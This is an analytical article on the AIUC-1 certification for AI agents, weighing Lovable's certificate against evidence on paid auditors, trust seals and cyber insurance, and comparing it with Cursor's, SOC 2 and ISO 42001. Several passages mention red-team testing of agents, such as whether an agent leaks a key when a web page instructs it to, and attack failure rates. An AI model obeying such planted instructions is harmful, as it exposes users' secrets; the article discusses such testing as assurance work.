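Economists call a company "judgment-proof" when it has too little money to pay for all the harm it might cause. Cristian Trout, who works with AIUC, explains in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) that such a company takes too little care because it can't lose more than it has. His paper is about the developers of advanced AI, but the same reasoning applies to an intermediary whose losses are capped.

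Lovable's case may be weaker still. Lovable hasn't said that it bought a policy, and without one AIUC would have no insured loss to share, however large s might be. AIUC would still collect its yearly fee, which Kvist indicated is usually five or six figures. A failure could damage AIUC's reputation, but AIUC would lack the incentive that is supposed to distinguish it from Moody's.

Even when there is a policy, L includes only what the insurer pays. In the earlier example of a retailer that lost $2 million, the contract limited the vendor's liability and the insurer paid $400,000. A certifier with a 10% share would lose $40,000, or 2% of the retailer's loss.

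### Paid auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on auditors' incentives comes from a randomised trial that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, India (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). The law required each plant in the study to hire a private auditor to measure its pollution three times a year and report the results. As with AIUC-1, the client chose and paid the auditor.

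The two-year trial covered 473 plants. The researchers randomly chose half of them in each of two regions for a new system with four parts:

- The plant had to use an auditor whom the researchers had picked at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee that was high enough to cover the work.
- Independent engineers returned unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
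- In the second year, the auditor's pay also depended on accuracy.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading below the legal limit. Many of these readings were just under it, presumably because much lower ones would have looked suspicious. The new system cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. In response, the plants reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest sites.

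Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the problem wasn't just dishonest individuals. The old system also had rules that seemed sensible. Audit teams needed fresh approval every two years, could audit no more than 15 plants a year, and could lose their licence for false reports. AIUC's accreditation of auditors resembles those rules, and the trial is a good reason to doubt that approving auditors in advance is enough.

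AIUC's certification differs from the Gujarat audits in important ways. Some Gujarat auditors charged less than the readings would have cost to take, so they had probably skipped some of the work. AIUC's fees leave more room for real testing, and AIUC runs its own attacks on the agent, so the auditor isn't the only source of evidence. Large audit firms such as Schellman also have other business to protect. Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other industries.

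The problem extends beyond Indian factories to rating agencies. The same paper cites Strobl and Xia, who compared ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

The trial also gives AIUC some support. The researchers changed all four parts at once, so they couldn't separate the effects experimentally, but they found other evidence that paying for accuracy helped in the second year. AIUC's bonus also pays for accuracy. But the engineers in Gujarat checked an auditor's work within weeks, while AIUC has to wait for a customer to discover a problem, make a claim and win it.

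AIUC could copy the repeat checks without changing how it sells insurance. An outside tester could attack one in five certified agents without warning, and AIUC could publish how often the results differed from its own.

### Trust seals on websites

The Gujarat auditors misreported what they measured. A certificate can also mislead if the certifier is honest but the wrong companies apply. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, studied TRUSTe, whose privacy seal appeared on many websites. A seal should make visitors more confident only if trustworthy sites earn it more often than untrustworthy ones. If the seal is easy to get, dubious sites may want it most because they have the most to gain from looking respectable.

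Edelman needed a measure of trustworthiness that didn't come from TRUSTe, so he used data from SiteAdvisor, which ran automated checks on websites. For example, it entered a new email address in each site's forms to see how much junk mail arrived, and installed downloads on separate virtual computers to look for spyware. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

Edelman's *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* reports that, among more than 500,000 popular sites, SiteAdvisor's data marked 5.4% of those with a TRUSTe seal as untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of those without one. The difference remained when he looked only at more complex commercial sites.

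TRUSTe (2006) rejected the conclusion. It said that, on average, 12% of applicants failed to earn its seal, and that every site it certified had to change something first. Those figures suggest that TRUSTe did some real screening, but not that certified sites were safer than others. AIUC can also say that vendors fix weaknesses before they pass, but that wouldn't show that certified agents are safer than others.

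TRUSTe had a fair complaint about the measurements, since its rules were about privacy. A site could send people hundreds of emails a week without breaking those rules. Edelman replied that ordinary users take a seal as a sign of good conduct in general. Lovable's customers could make a similar mistake by assuming that a certificate for the agent also covers the apps it builds.

Like AIUC, TRUSTe took fees from the companies it certified. But BBBOnline, a competing seal with somewhat stricter requirements, did better, and Edelman considered it a positive sign, though of limited value. This is encouraging for AIUC, whose technical tests are far more demanding than TRUSTe's reliance on user complaints and companies' descriptions of themselves. Lovable had an obvious reason to seek a certificate after its bad spring, but it still had to pass those tests.

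A better comparison may be how AIUC and the privacy certifier TRUSTe enforce their standards after certification. TRUSTe reportedly withdrew only two seals in ten years. It received 3,416 complaints from January 2003 onwards, and by its own account none required a member to change anything. Mindgard says AIUC hasn't published a procedure for certified agents that fail a quarterly test. AIUC could answer much of the criticism by publishing how many applicants it refuses and how many certificates it withdraws.

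### Do insurers make their clients safer?

Cyber insurance is the closest test of AIUC's theory. Cyber insurers also examine a client's security before they sell a policy, and they can demand improvements. LawAI, a legal research institute, says insurers in general set safety standards as a condition of cover, charge safer clients lower premiums, conduct audits and refuse to pay some claims.

The results have been disappointing. Trout cites Talesh and Cunningham (2021), who found that insurers had adopted new data tools for marketing and pricing, but that the effect on their own behaviour was "largely symbolic". Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) found that some insurers made matters worse by hiring lawyers who buried damaging information to reduce clients' legal liability. After a breach, for instance, a lawyer may keep the investigators' findings confidential, so other companies can't learn from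 them.

Neither finding comes from a randomised trial, and insurers have done better elsewhere. Trout cites research showing that compulsory insurance improved outcomes for environmental damage. He also cites strong evidence that car insurance makes drivers less careful, although car insurers' crash ratings are one of the industry's successes. The effect of insurance seems to depend on whether the insurer finds it cheaper to prevent harm or to avoid paying for it.

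AIUC has some advantages over a typical cyber insurer. It specialises in one kind of risk and attacks the product every quarter instead of relying mainly on a questionnaire. AIUC-1 also requires vendors to record what their agents do, which makes a failure harder to hide. But the law on AI agents is unsettled, and Trout argues that insurers do more to prevent harm when liability is clear and strict.

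Trout's framework is also awkward for his own company. He expects insurers to add relatively little safety when a product harms its own customers, because the seller already has a reason to keep them happy. Much of the harm AIUC advertises coverage for is of this kind, such as a wrong refund or an invented answer. Insurers can do more when customers can't judge how safe a product is, which is true of most of Lovable's customers.

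Insurers can do the most for outsiders, such as a clinic's patients, who can't protect themselves by choosing a different platform. But an insurer has a financial reason to protect those patients only if it would have to pay for a leak from the clinic's app, and AIUC hasn't published policy wording that covers such a leak.

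## Was Lovable the first, and what is the certificate worth to a buyer?

Lovable was probably the first coding agent platform to earn an AIUC-1 certificate. The most serious earlier candidate is Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, but there is no public sign that it ever held one. Any lead Lovable had was short, because Cursor had the same certificate by late August, and Cursor has disclosed more about its certification.

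### Did Cognition get there first?

The doubt goes back to AIUC's launch in July 2025, when VentureBeat reported that AIUC was working with Cognition and with Ada, which makes customer-service agents, to revive sales that had stalled because buyers didn't trust AI. The article mentions no certificate for either company, though a reader could easily assume that AIUC had certified both. Kvist described only "independent tests" of Ada's agent, which he said helped Ada win over a social media company. AIUC's launch release, *The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launches with $15M* (2025), named no certified company.

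Ada had a certificate by then. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Ada* (2025) dates Ada's AIUC-1 entry to 22 July 2025, the day before AIUC's public launch. The Alliance, a non-profit that contributed to AIUC-1, keeps a public register of companies' security credentials. Its entry for Alpharun, a sales-coaching tool, is dated a day earlier. The register only began to accept AIUC-1 on 30 June 2026 (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026), so the 2025 dates presumably refer to the certificates themselves.

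Cognition, however, may have worked with AIUC without ever receiving a certificate. In November 2025, Kvist told The Cognitive Revolution that AIUC worked with four startups as "founding technical contributors" to the standard: Ada, Intercom, Cognition and the image generator Recraft. The register has AIUC-1 entries for Ada, Intercom and Recraft, but those for Intercom and Recraft date from January 2026, so AIUC was already "working with" companies that had no certificate yet. Why You Should Join called Cognition an early customer, which is also compatible with an assessment that never led to a certificate.

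Cognition's website supports this reading. In May 2026, the only compliance document on its trust centre was a SOC 2 report, and its security documentation names SOC 2 under audits and certification. If Cognition had earned the first certificate for a coding agent, it would have had good reason to list it there. It could still have held one privately or let one lapse, and only AIUC, which issues every certificate, can rule that out.

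Even a 2025 certificate for Devin would have meant something different from Lovable's, because AIUC added the requirements on secrets (A008) and generated code (B010) after January 2026. Lovable can most safely claim to be the first coding agent certified under the rules written for coding agents.

### Cursor's certificate

Cursor makes a code editor with a built-in agent, mainly for professional programmers. Moras announced Cursor's certificate in an undated post. ConductAtlas' *Cursor Security Practices* (2026) records that Cursor's security page listed only SOC 2 on 16 July 2026. By 27 August it also listed AIUC-1, ISO 42001 and ISO 27001, a general standard for information security. Moras described the two ISO certificates as still in progress, so the post probably came out before the page changed.

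These dates don't strictly prove that Lovable was ahead, because companies sometimes announce a certificate weeks after they get it. But Moras never claims that Cursor was first, and a direct competitor of Lovable would very likely have said so if it were true.

Cursor is more open than Lovable about what the testers examined. Moras names Schellman as the auditor and says the tests covered the agent in Cursor's editor and the cloud agents, which run on remote computers. The testers ran several thousand scenarios over two rounds, including requests for vulnerable code, unsafe commands and attempts to delete data. The audit report, with the scope and detailed results, is available on request. Lovable's July posts gave neither the auditor nor the scope.

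Cursor says the testers used "a representative enterprise configuration" and exercised safeguards such as rules, hooks (a company's own checks on what the agent does) and Auto-review, which evaluates risky commands before they run. This is sensible if most corporate customers use those settings, but the results may not apply to a programmer who installs Cursor on a personal laptop without the company's rules or hooks. A buyer should get the list of settings from the report and copy them.

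The same question matters even more for Lovable, whose corporate customers often discover that staff have been using it for months. If the auditor examined an enterprise workspace with strict publishing rules, the certificate provides little evidence about an app that someone in marketing built on a free account.

### Who else has one?

Most of the dates below come from the Cloud Security Alliance's register, which lists Alpharun, Ada, Pointer, Recraft, Intercom, UiPath, Immobiliare.it and Fieldguide. The rest come from company announcements and, for Cursor, changes to its security page.

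| Company | What the certified product does | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Alpharun | Sales coaching | 21 July 2025 |
| Ada | Customer service | 22 July 2025 |
| Pointer | Office workflows | 16 October 2025 |
| Recraft | Image generation | 4 January 2026 |
| Intercom | Customer service (Fin) | 11 January 2026 |
| ElevenLabs | Voice calls | By 11 February 2026 |
| UiPath | Business process automation | 26 February 2026 |
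| Immobiliare.it | Voice agent for a property site | 12 March 2026 |
| Fieldguide | Audit and advisory work | 13 April 2026 |
| Lovable | Coding | Announced 22 July 2026 |
| Cursor | Coding | Listed by 27 August 2026 |

Harvey, which makes AI for lawyers, is certified too, bringing the total to at least twelve.

At least five of the twelve certified companies have been called the first of their kind. Lovable claims the title for coding platforms, Harvey for legal AI, and Fieldguide (2026) for audit and advisory software. An online reference page, *AIUC-1 — AI Agent Certification Standard*, gives similar titles to ElevenLabs for voice and UiPath for enterprise automation. Intercom called itself "one of the first companies" to be certified. The twelve certificates cover almost as many kinds of product, so nearly every newly certified company can be first in some category. A company earns the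 title by moving early, so the title isn't evidence that its agent is safer than a competitor's.

The first five certificates in the table also came from a different process, because AIUC didn't accredit its first outside auditor, Schellman, until February 2026. The companies that hold them may have had outside help, but not from an accredited auditor. A buyer considering one of their products should ask who did the most recent annual audit.

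Buyers can start with the register, but they can't use it to confirm that a certificate is still valid. Ada's entry showed no renewal by late August 2026, more than twelve months after its listed date, although Ada's *Trust and safety* page lists AIUC-1 next to SOC 2. Ada may well have renewed without updating the entry. The Cloud Security Alliance says each outside certificate is "issued and maintained by its own governing body". Companies also choose whether to add AIUC-1 to their listing, so a missing entry is only weak evidence that a company isn't certified.

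### How does it compare with SOC 2 and ISO 42001?

A corporate buyer will usually have seen a SOC 2 report, and perhaps an ISO 42001 certificate. Kvist told VentureBeat that SOC 2 "doesn't say anything about AI" and misses, for example, invented answers and tool calls. *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* also says that SOC 2 doesn't cover agent-specific risks, and that ISO 42001 doesn't target an agent's behaviour.

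| | AIUC-1 | SOC 2 | ISO 42001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the assessor examines | A particular agent and its safeguards | The company's general controls over its service and data | The company's system for managing AI |
| Do testers have to attack the agent? | Yes, at least every quarter | No | No |
| Who oversees the scheme or its assessors? | AIUC | AICPA, the American accountants' institute | Accreditation bodies |
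| A question it can help with | Will the agent reveal a key if a web page tells it to? | Do people who leave the company lose their access to customer data? | Does someone assess the risks before the company adopts a new use of AI? |

Of the three, only AIUC-1 would normally show a buyer how the agent behaves under attack. That gap in the other two matters because a company could have excellent rules about staff passwords and a well-run AI committee while its agent writes customers' payment keys into public web pages.

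The SOC 2 Type 2 reports that Cognition and Cursor hold cover how controls worked over a period, usually several months, while most companies finish AIUC-1 certification in four to eight weeks. A longer record is better evidence that an ordinary process works, such as removing a former employee's access. SOC 2 is also more relevant than AIUC-1 to the flaw in account permissions that exposed old Lovable projects in April 2026. A SOC 2 audit could still miss a flaw like that, since auditors usually check a sample of controls and don't try every combination of accounts and projects.

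ISO 42001 is more useful than AIUC-1 for judging whether a company will handle its next AI product responsibly. The audit firm Sensiba says a company doesn't need ISO 42001 before getting AIUC-1, but having it may mean the company already meets some of AIUC-1's requirements. Zeltser advises buyers to look for both certifications. Fieldguide, Intercom and Cursor have both.

None of the three assesses an app that a customer builds with Lovable.

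### Do buyers ask for it?

The best evidence that buyers ask for the certificate comes from people who sell it. AIUC's co-founder Rajiv Dattani told The Cognitive Revolution that large banks and technology companies ask vendors for their AIUC-1 report because it answers most of their questions in one document. He also named security and risk leaders from JPMorgan Chase, Confluent and Anthropic among those helping to shape the standard. Their involvement shows interest, but a bank can advise on a standard without requiring its suppliers to meet it.

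Ada's sale to the social media company is the most specific example of the certificate helping a vendor, but Kvist didn't name the buyer or say how long the sale would otherwise have taken. The buyer may have cared about the test results rather than the certificate, which was brand new and nobody outside AIUC's circle would have recognised.

LRQA, an assurance firm that was looking for pilot clients for AIUC-1, quotes Dattani as saying that over 95% of companies' AI pilots never reach production, mainly because of legal and security concerns. Even if that is right, it doesn't show that a certificate would get more of them into production. Why You Should Join reports that 29% of vendors have lost a deal because they lacked a compliance certification, and that 72% have gone through an audit specifically to win a client. Those figures are about certifications in general, most of which are far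 better known than AIUC-1. IT Brief Australia reports in its coverage of UiPath's certificate that many companies ask vendors to demonstrate controls over their AI, but a vendor could do that without AIUC-1.

The spread of Lovable and Cursor is evidence that buyers didn't insist on the certificate. Moras says 70% of the Fortune 500 used Cursor at the time of its certificate, and Lovable had reached employees at nearly two-thirds of those companies by August. Most of that growth must have come before certification. The certificate could still matter when a company moves from scattered use by its staff to an official contract. Gustafsson tells users that it will be easier to bring Lovable into "more sensitive workflows", which is plausible, but it is a prediction from the company that had just paid for the certificate.

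Vendors may want the certificate even if few buyers ask for it. On the podcast, host Nathan Labenz described a conversation with Andrew Lee, who was launching an agent called Tasklet, the episode's sponsor. Lee said that his agents had behaved well, but that he would like insurance anyway to show corporate customers. Konrad (2025), in *Can Insurance Help AI Startups Grow?*, found that founders' reactions to AIUC's launch ranged from optimism to complaints about a "new racket" that startups would have to pay for. Both reactions are reasonable, because a certificate saves a vendor work only if customers accept it in place of their own questionnaires, and is otherwise just another expense.

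### What to ask for

The report behind the certificate is worth much more to a buyer than the badge. Kvist said that much of the standard is about disclosure, so that a hospital and a retailer can read the same results and reach different decisions. He said that agents fail up to 25% of certain kinds of attack in the first round of testing, and that the failure rate often falls by 90% after the company adds safeguards. That is a large improvement if it holds up against new attacks, but a rate that started at 25% would still be 2.5%, or one attempt in 40. A buyer might accept that rate for rude answers but not for deleted databases.

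A company considering Lovable should ask for four documents, probably under a confidentiality agreement:

- **The scope of the audit.** This should name the agent, model versions, tools, data flows and settings. Zeltser warns that a vague description such as "the agent" usually means the certificate won't cover what the buyer actually uses. For Lovable, the buyer should also check whether the scope includes the servers that store projects and chats, and whether testers attacked any finished apps.
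- **The latest quarterly test.** The buyer should compare its date and model versions with the product on offer today, and look at the results for each kind of attack.
- **The open findings.** These are the weaknesses that the testers found and Lovable hasn't fixed, with the severity of each, the person responsible and the deadline. An empty list is possible, but the buyer should then ask what the testers found in the first round.
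- **The insurance policy wording, if there is a policy.** A summary won't settle whether the buyer can claim directly, or whether the policy covers a leak from a generated app.

For a high-risk use, certification specific to the buyer may be a better option than any of these. Kvist said in November 2025 that AIUC was experimenting with certifying an agent for one customer, with that customer's policies and in its environment. A bank that plans to connect Lovable to real account data could ask for such a test and make it a condition of the contract.
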